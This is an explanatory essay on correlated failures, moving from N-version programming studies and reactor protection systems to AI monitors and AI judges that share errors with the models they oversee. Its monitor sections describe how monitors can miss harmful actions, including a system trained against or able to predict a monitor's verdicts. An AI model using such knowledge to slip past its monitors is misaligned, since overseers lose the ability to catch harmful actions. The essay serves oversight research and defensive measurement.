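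The critics also pointed to a later UCLA study of six flight-control programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because a voter compares outputs, and two different mistakes can produce a wrong output on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. Its specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

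Another objection was that programs that fail together may give different wrong answers, so no wrong answer wins the vote. The reply was that a system with no answer has also failed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but the objection is partly right for systems that can stop safely. The Gothenburg railway, for example, turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

Later work supports Knight and Leveson's conclusion that independently written programs do not fail independently, and partly supports their critics' argument about the development process. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent. According to *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995), the average trio of those programs failed only four times less often than a single program. In a later experiment with a stricter process, the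 factor was about 13. Better management reduced the number of shared faults, but it did not make the remaining failures independent.

### Easy and hard inputs

The mathematical explanation was published a few months before the experiment's results. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine all the programmers who might have written a given program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose programs would fail on x, which measures the input's difficulty.

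Pick two of these programmers at random and let them work separately. The chance that both programs fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, each weighted by how often it arrives in use, the joint failure rate is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

because the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The term (E[θ])² is the squared mean failure rate, which is what independence would give. The variance is added to it, and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programmers who never meet will therefore still fail together more often than chance predicts if some inputs are harder than others.

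Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 0.1, and that two programs fail independently within each group. Each program then fails at an overall rate of 0.0109, and both fail together at a rate of 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.0010. That is over eight times the rate of 0.00012 we would get if their failures were independent across all inputs. The joint rate is higher because once one program has failed, there is a 92% chance that the input was hard, and so a 9% chance that the other program fails as well.

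| | 10% hard inputs | 30% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each program | 0.0109 | 0.0307 |
| Joint failure rate if independent | 0.00012 | 0.00094 |
| Actual joint failure rate | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

If the hard share rises to 30%, the joint rate triples, although neither program has changed. An engineer also can't measure the excess once and correct for it from then on, because the shift lowers the ratio of the joint rate to the independent figure from 8.4 to 3.2.

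Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that inputs keep arriving in the same proportions. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) likewise note that a single program's measured reliability applies only to the environment in which it was measured.

Adding programs helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two in every 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail on fewer than one input in a billion. With realistic variation in how difficult the inputs are, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. On inputs where more than half of programs fail, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote among five is wrong 68% of the time.

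The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that programmers might write, so a particular pair may share many failures or none. Difficulty can also come from the structure of the task rather than from how hard the problem is for the programmer, as in the "error masking" that Bishop describes. Suppose an output is "yes" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition then shows only when all the others are false. If that happens for 10% of inputs, and two programs independently get the condition wrong 1% of the time, each shows an error on 0.1% of inputs. Both show an error on 0.001% of inputs, ten times the rate expected if the errors they show were independent. The anti-missile program contains many such steps, so Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case.

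### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), where two teams use different methods of development. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

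Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative here when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

If, in the example above, 10% of inputs are still hard for each method but the two sets of hard inputs don't overlap, each program still fails at a rate of 0.0109. Both programs now fail on the same input at a rate of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.001², or about 0.00002. This is about a sixth of the rate if they failed independently and a 48th of the rate when the hard inputs coincide.

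This advantage is fragile. With the same numbers, if someone rewrote program B so that it was prone to fail on A's hard inputs instead of its own, the joint failure rate would rise 48-fold. Each program's own failure rate would stay the same, so testing the programs separately would not detect the change.

Ordinary maintenance can make programs less likely to fail independently. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004), Popov and Littlewood point out that the earlier models describe programs at one moment, whereas real programs get debugged, which can make each one more reliable and the set less diverse. Suppose two programs have the same hard inputs, and 8% of each program's failures occur on easy inputs. If testing removed all of those easy-input failures, each program's failure rate would fall by 8%, but the rate at which both fail together would hardly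 change, because nearly all joint failures occur on the hard inputs.

It is also unclear which differences in method help. Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared. Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because the separation would have restricted the conversations in which software and system engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

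### The experiment repeated with AI

Hiring 27 programmers to write the same program separately was never practical outside research, but AI agents can now write many versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 different models, and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

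The programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence (z = 29.20). The ratio was ten in 1986. However, one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures, and without it the ratio would be about 14. The lower ratio therefore does not mean that AI agents' programs fail more independently than students' programs.

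Using different tools did not make the mistakes much more varied. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. Ron and colleagues also blame some failures on an ambiguity in how the specification compares angles, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that none of their shared faults came from the specification.

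Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible trios, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. They consider this strong evidence that the technique is useful. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed about 0.3 times. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one bad program. Without it, the average single program would have failed only 173 times.

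Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks: 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They kept programs that passed three basic tests, then measured how much of the gain available under independence a vote actually achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if independent − average reliability of one program).

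Reliability, the share of problems solved without failing any test, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

| Programs in the vote | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Mixing models made the most difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. The choice of models also mattered, and the pair whose failures overlapped least achieved 0.69 in votes among five. Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones, which is consistent with difficulty causing the overlap. When Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs, they often found that one misunderstanding had caused many patterns of failure. On one problem, 34 programs failed in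 16 different ways, mostly for the same reason.

No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pair reached 0.97. The study did not include the largest models, and the researchers removed problems that were too easy or too hard for most programs, so the percentages would differ with other models or problems. Still, a developer with one clearly superior model may do better to use it alone than to let weaker ones vote.

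### From programs to monitors

The mathematics of overlapping failures also applies to a monitor and the system it oversees, even though the two do not vote. Littlewood and colleagues observe that engineers often write separate code to keep a program's commands within safe limits, and that what matters is how likely this code is to fail at the same time as the program.

For an AI system, let a(x) be the chance that it does something harmful on input x, and m(x) the chance that the monitor would miss it. If the two are independent for any given input, the rate of unnoticed harm is

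E[a] · E[m] + Cov(a, m).

In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, suppose the system misbehaves on 0.1% of easy inputs and 10% of hard ones, and the monitor misses misbehaviour at the same rates. Averaged over all inputs, the monitor's miss rate would be about 1%. But the system does most of its harm on hard inputs, so the monitor misses 9% of actual harmful actions. A developer who planted test cases evenly across the inputs would measure a miss rate of about 1%.

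The students' programs did not change during the experiment, but developers keep retraining AI systems. If an update shifts a system's misbehaviour to inputs where its monitor is weak, the covariance between their failures rises.

The assumption that failures are independent on any given input is also less safe for monitors than for the students' programs, none of which had been adjusted in response to another. If a developer trains a system against a monitor's verdicts, or if the system can predict them, the monitor may miss most of the system's harmful actions, and the difficulty of the inputs no longer determines how often both fail together. In the example, the rate of unnoticed harm could then rise from 0.1% of inputs to 1.1%, the rate at which the system does any harm.

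Voting among programs applies only partly to monitors. Programs in a vote all compute the same answer, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Monitors can miss harmful actions or flag harmless ones, and a voting rule that reduces one error can increase the other. Suppose an operator runs two monitors, each with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and flags an action if either monitor does. If the system takes a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, independent monitors would together miss about one harmful action every four days. If both monitors miss 21% of the same hard fifth of harmful actions and 1% of the rest, each still has 95% recall, but together they miss nearly one a day. The rule could also double false alarms, from 1,000 a day to 2,000.

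An operator may not notice when two monitors fail together. If only one monitor flags an action, the operator can investigate the disagreement, but if both miss it, nothing prompts an investigation. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures because they had a reference program that gave the right answers, but nobody has an equivalent for harmful behaviour.

If failures are rare, even long testing does not establish whether programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that two independent ones would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly take this as evidence of independence.

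AI monitors miss far more often than that, so developers can at least measure how much the misses overlap. They need to run all the monitors on the same labelled cases and count the cases that all of them miss, instead of multiplying separate miss rates, and repeat the test after each update. In the example with two monitors, 1,000 harmful cases with the current system's mix of easy and hard ones would produce about nine joint misses if the same cases are hard for both monitors, and two or three if the monitors are independent.

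## AI judges that share the errors of the models they judge

An AI judge is a language model that grades or reviews another model's work. It usually receives the task, the other model's answer and instructions for grading, and returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, filter out bad answers and provide rewards in training.

A judge often has no answer key and has to rely on its own knowledge. If it would have made a mistake itself, it may well accept that mistake from another model.

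### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose a judge misses 60% of the errors that it would itself make and 5% of all others. If a share s of the judged model's errors are of the shared kind, the judge misses

0.60 · s + 0.05 · (1 − s)

of them in total. With s at 10% it misses about 11%, and with s at 40% it misses 27%. The judge is the same in both cases. A developer who tested it on answers from many models would get one average figure, which might not be right for any of them.

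An update can raise the fraction of a model's errors that its AI judge shares without adding any shared errors. Suppose a model makes 2,000 errors a week, and retraining removes 1,500 that the judge doesn't share. The number of shared errors stays the same, but their fraction of the total is four times as large.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 200 | 200 |
| Other errors | 1,800 | 300 |
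| Errors caught | 1,790 | 365 |
| Errors missed | 210 | 135 |
| Share missed | 10.5% | 27% |

The model now makes fewer errors, but the number the judge catches has fallen by 80%, while the number it misses has fallen by only 36%. A developer who still assumed that the judge misses 10.5% of errors would infer from the 365 it caught that it had missed about 43, when it had missed 135. Training a model on the judge's verdicts would tend to reduce the errors the judge catches more than the ones it misses.

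A judge's accuracy can also mislead when the model it judges is usually right. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but catches no errors. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, the accepted answers are 84% accurate and the gain is 14 percentage points.

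Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another family of models. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more accurate judges overall, but they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. A developer who picks a judge by its overall accuracy could therefore get one that is worse at catching its own family's errors.

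### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Two good models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For multiple-choice questions, it compares the observed agreement

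c_obs = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

with the agreement expected from two independent models,

c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · (1/|D|) Σₓ 1/(|O(x)| − 1).

D is the set of questions, O(x) is the set of options for question x, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The average probability that each model gives to the correct option is p̄₁ or p̄₂. The first term of c_exp is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option, if each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. The similarity is then

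κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The value is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and positive when they agree more often.

Suppose two models, each certain of its answers, give the same answer to 75% of four-option questions. If both are 80% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, and κₚ is 0.28. If both are 50% accurate, the expected agreement is 33%, and κₚ is 0.625. The less accurate pair must share many more of its wrong answers to reach the same 75%.

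### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favor models similar to themselves. They asked 39 models the same 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once without options. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

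Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

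They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. If that continues, judges will share more errors with the models they judge just as people become less able to check the work themselves.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They studied over 350 models, using the published answers from two leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face. The lower half of the table gives their regression results in percentage points of agreement.

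| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of the same developer | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Effect of the same base architecture | not available | +7.6 |
| Effect of both models being more accurate than average by one standard deviation | +13.5 | +5.0 |

On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer. A judge from another company may therefore add little independence if it and the model it judges are both among the most accurate.

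Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the judged model on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers per 100 questions and rejects 5 right ones, so the model's accuracy appears to be 64%. If their wrong answers were random, the judge would accept only 5 wrong ones, and the measured accuracy would be the true 60%. In the real data, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models related to them, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

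### Predicting shared failures from ordinary text

Measuring overlap this way requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict it from ordinary writing instead. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how different any two models' responses were with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of both texts joined together, the distance is

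NCD = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

If two texts compress to 500 and 600 bytes separately and 900 bytes together, the distance between them is (900 − 500)/600, or about 0.67. If they shared more patterns, the combined text would compress to fewer bytes.

Some of this distance reflects only which characters the models use. Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in each response, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled distance could predict. The remainder reflects the order of the bytes, and they treat it as a sign of how differently the two models generate text.

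They then tested all 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts per question, and counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer. Pairs whose text differed more shared fewer failures. After controlling for ability and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in text and shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The excess of shared failures over the expected level was 0.167 in the least diverse group of pairs and 0.086 in the most diverse.

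A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, so a developer could use the method to shortlist judges but not to estimate how many errors a particular judge will miss. Without the scrambling correction, the compression distance had a slight correlation in the opposite direction, so a developer who skipped that step might choose the wrong judge. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models by this measure makes a combined system more reliable.

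### An overlap that changes with each generation

If the similarity between two models' errors depends on their accuracy, developer, architecture and training, an update to either model can change it. A figure such as "the judge misses 11% of errors" therefore applies only to the versions of the judge and the judged model that were tested.

Most of this evidence compares different models at one time, so what happens when a single model improves has to be inferred. Lu and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by comparing Qwen models before and after the later training stages that teach them to reason. Afterward, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they gained more from checking answers from other model families. A developer could not have predicted both effects from the models' higher accuracy.

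Measuring the miss rate again takes less work here than for rare harmful actions. About 29 labelled errors would usually be enough to tell a miss rate of 10.5% from one of 27%, according to the sample-size formula from the discussion of pre-deployment evaluation. The errors must come from the current version of the judged model, and someone must find them without the judge's help.

### Bad labels, hard questions and tempting options

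Models can appear to share errors because a benchmark's answer key is wrong. Suppose 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. Good models will all give the true answer to those questions, and the benchmark will count it as the same error. These cases are at most 2 of every 40 errors for models that score 60%, but could be 2 of every 5 for models that score 95%. Bad labels could therefore make errors seem to converge as models improve, even if the models' real mistakes were no more alike.

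Tempting wrong options have a similar effect. If one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of every model's errors, two independent models that both err will choose the same option 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and CAPA also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options.

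Tieman and Markou correct for this by using the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract errors. They don't correct for difficulty, because they use only the two models' overall error rates to calculate how often both should be wrong. Hard questions alone would therefore push the excess above zero, but they are equally hard for every pair, so they do not easily explain why more diverse pairs share fewer failures. Goel and colleagues checked difficulty separately and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, too little to explain the trend with capability.

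Some evidence that models make the same errors is weaker than it looks. *ADAGE* (2026), a multiple-choice test of proverbs in several languages, reports that over 50% of models' wrong answers fall on the most popular wrong option, compared with 33% for an even spread. But if ten models each chose one of three wrong options at random, the most popular option would receive 49% of the choices on average. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found another artefact in the errors of 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mostly from one very small model.

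Questions without answer options avoid these problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities, such as those in physics-style guessing contests, and measured each error in powers of ten. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed that common trend, different models' errors on the same questions still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer keys as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%, so bad labels were not the main cause. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. The researchers can't tell whether the cause is similar training text or something about the questions.

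Kim and colleagues also ran a test without multiple-choice options, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' ratings differed from a human's in similar ways, with a typical correlation of about 0.65. This correlation is harder to interpret because any quirk in the human's ratings shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

The best check on actual grading comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). It studied Jev, a model that picks from a list of permitted grades and gives its confidence without writing any reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong grade 96.0% of the time. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong grade to other work that people had graded the same way. This baseline accounts for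 any strictness the judges share. More expensive judges from the same companies repeated the errors 94.8% of the time.

Some of Jev's confident errors may be defensible grades, because human graders disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 that occurred in work graded by several people. But across all of Jev's errors, confident or not, the other judges repeated the wrong grade 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six of seven test sets.

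The cause of a shared error matters less for oversight than for science. If the same wrong option or argument misleads both models, the judge will miss the error whatever the cause. The exception is when the label is wrong, because then there was no error to miss. The cause does affect the fix, because a different judge can help when one model has a gap in its knowledge, but not when a question misleads every model.

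### How much a panel of judges adds

Developers often respond to the faults of one judge by adding more. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then N judges provide about as much information as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine judges from seven families at 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

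Debate between models can increase their agreement without reducing the errors they share. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models debate their estimates for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. An operator who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have become much more confident without justification.

### Judges from another developer in real tasks

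Most of these results come from test questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on more ordinary work, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five planted errors in each. The reviewers in the table saw only the finished work. F1 combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its comments that matched a planted error.

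| Reviewer | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 27.0% |

None of the three outside reviewers had an F1 significantly different from Claude's, but pairs of reviews differed more clearly. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its differences from Claude. Independent reviewers with the same individual results would have found about 96 errors, so even the mixed pair's findings overlapped more than chance would predict.

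The experiment probably understates the danger of shared errors, because Claude had planted the errors on instruction rather than making them unknowingly. But the scoring may have exaggerated the danger. The texts were in Korean, and the program that scored the reviews may have given too little credit to Claude's, many of which were in English.

Errors that models make on their own provide a fairer test. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images without identifying which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. This supports using a different model as the judge, but it does not show that the judge has to come from another developer.

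It is not yet clear from real code reviews whether AI judges share the errors of the models they judge. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that three of four review bots wrote 58% to 65% more comments on code from their own company's product. However, a few heavily reviewed changes account for most of the gap, and the study counted comments rather than bugs caught.

### A stronger relative or a weaker stranger

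A weak judge from another developer may catch few of a model's errors even if it shares few of them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the answers of the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models were best at catching the errors of Claude, the weakest of them. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 was also worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to detect.

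A stronger judge from the same model family can catch many more errors. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), review agents caught 47.7% of known bugs in proposed code changes when they ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% when they ran on Claude Opus 5. People had found all these bugs at some point, so the test doesn't measure how many bugs both people and models overlook.

None of these studies directly compares a stronger, related judge with a weaker, unrelated one on the same model's natural errors. The earlier example suggests that an update can change which is better. Suppose the judge that misses 60% of shared errors and 5% of others is the related one, and the unrelated judge misses 30% of both kinds. The related judge is better until about 45% of the errors are shared. When 40% are shared, it misses 27% of all errors and the unrelated judge misses 30%. Using both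 would then miss only about 8% if their misses are otherwise independent, but would raise more false alarms.

A judge can also catch errors it would have made itself if it has better evidence than the first model had. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can usefully check its own work by looking up a source, repeating a calculation or comparing several attempts that disagree. *JuryProbe* (2026) checks a panel's approvals against outside sources only when the judges are likely to share a mistake. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that judges helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics, where a model can check an answer step by step, and less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

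## Trusted monitors and the Sizewell B reactor protection system

The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can each shut down its reactor. The primary one runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it also does other jobs, such as testing its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was only that the system fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed it. The secondary system is hard-wired, with no software, and does much less, so a claim that its design has no faults is at least believable.

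In engineering, a demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to act. A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For two safeguards, the product of these probabilities equals the chance that both fail only when their failures are independent, and the failures of separately built systems usually are not. Adding the covariance of the failures corrects the product, but Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) point out in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* that estimating the covariance from tests seems as hard as directly measuring how often both safeguards fail together.

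Littlewood and Rushby (2012) avoid this problem in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* by asking whether the simple system can fail at all, instead of how often it fails. One author's work on the assessment of Sizewell B prompted this approach.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Here, A is the software system and B is the hard-wired system. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never fail dangerously, however long it is used. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so an assessor gives a probability that it is imperfect. The argument has four steps.

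1. The reactor loses its protection on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so a joint failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. An imperfect B might still work on most demands, but the argument assumes the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
4. Whether B is perfect is a fact about its design and is the same for every demand. Once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on one demand gives no further information about B's perfection, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

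The result is

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the pair would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, compared with about 3,000 to establish A's failure rate.

The figure of one in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the pair will never fail from a design fault, and a 1% chance that it will fail as often as once in 1,000 demands.

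Perfection also differs from meeting a specification, because the specification may be wrong. A mathematical proof that B meets its specification is strong evidence of perfection, but it doesn't establish that the specification is correct.

### Doubts that go together

The assessor doesn't know either number exactly, and the uncertainties may be linked. If A fails during testing, the assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, which would cast doubt on B as well. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that both numbers are close to zero or that both are twice as high as stated. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of their product is 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.02, or one in 50,000, which is twice what the bound would be if the uncertainties weren't linked.

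Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a third number, C, for the probability of a fault common to both systems. They assume that such a fault would make the pair fail on every demand, and that nothing else links the assessor's doubts. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates for the two systems if there is no common fault. With C at one in 100,000, a limit that UK civil nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common faults, the bound for the example is about one in 50,000.

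As engineers improve both systems, C soon becomes the largest term. If P_A and P_B were each one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000.

Littlewood and Povyakalo consider C the hardest of the three numbers to judge, so they derived bounds that instead use only the assessor's confidence in each system separately. These bounds can be very conservative. An assessor might be 95% sure that A fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and 95% sure that the chance of B being imperfect is below 1%. The bound on the average failure rate is then about 5%, because the two beliefs might either both be true or both be false.

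### When the mix of demands changes

A's failure rate holds for one mix of demands and has to be measured again when the mix changes, whereas B's perfection covers every demand and so doesn't depend on the mix. This consequence for changing systems is an inference from the paper's argument, not a result in the paper.

Suppose A fails on 0.01% of common demands and 1% of unusual ones. If a tenth of demands are unusual, its overall failure rate is about one in 900. If half are unusual, it is about one in 200. The chance that B is imperfect is 1% in both cases, so the bound on the chance that both fail rises from about one in 90,000 to one in 20,000. Even if A failed on every demand, the bound would be one in 100. For two safeguards that both fail sometimes, the engineer would have to measure both failure rates and the covariance again.

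This advantage disappears if B is only nearly perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, propose the weaker standard of "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the system would probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor with about 100 demands over 50 years, a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands would meet this standard. But a system that always failed on one rare kind of demand could also meet it if that kind made up one in 20,000 demands. If that kind later made up one in ten demands, the failure rate would rise to one in ten.

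Even a perfect monitor is useful only if it checks the right property. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor worked as specified. Its designers had chosen a limit that suited normal flight but not a stall.

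In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel although other tanks had plenty. The computer in charge of moving fuel between the tanks was faulty, and its commands never reached the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of false alarms.

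### What trust in a monitor covers

Researchers who use a trusted model as a monitor also pair a complex system with a simpler safeguard. According to *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not*, a trusted model is normally one for which there is strong evidence that it isn't consistently pursuing harmful long-term goals. In other words, it lacks either the disposition or the ability to work against its overseers. A trusted model might still be bad at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

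In the million-action example, an update cut the monitor's recall on 100 daily harmful actions from 95% to 80%. Suppose there is also a chance that the developer was wrong to trust the monitor, in which case it would miss all 100.

| Chance that trust is misplaced | Recall if it is not | Expected misses per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 95% | 6 |
| 1% | 80% | 21 |
| 0% | 80% | 20 |

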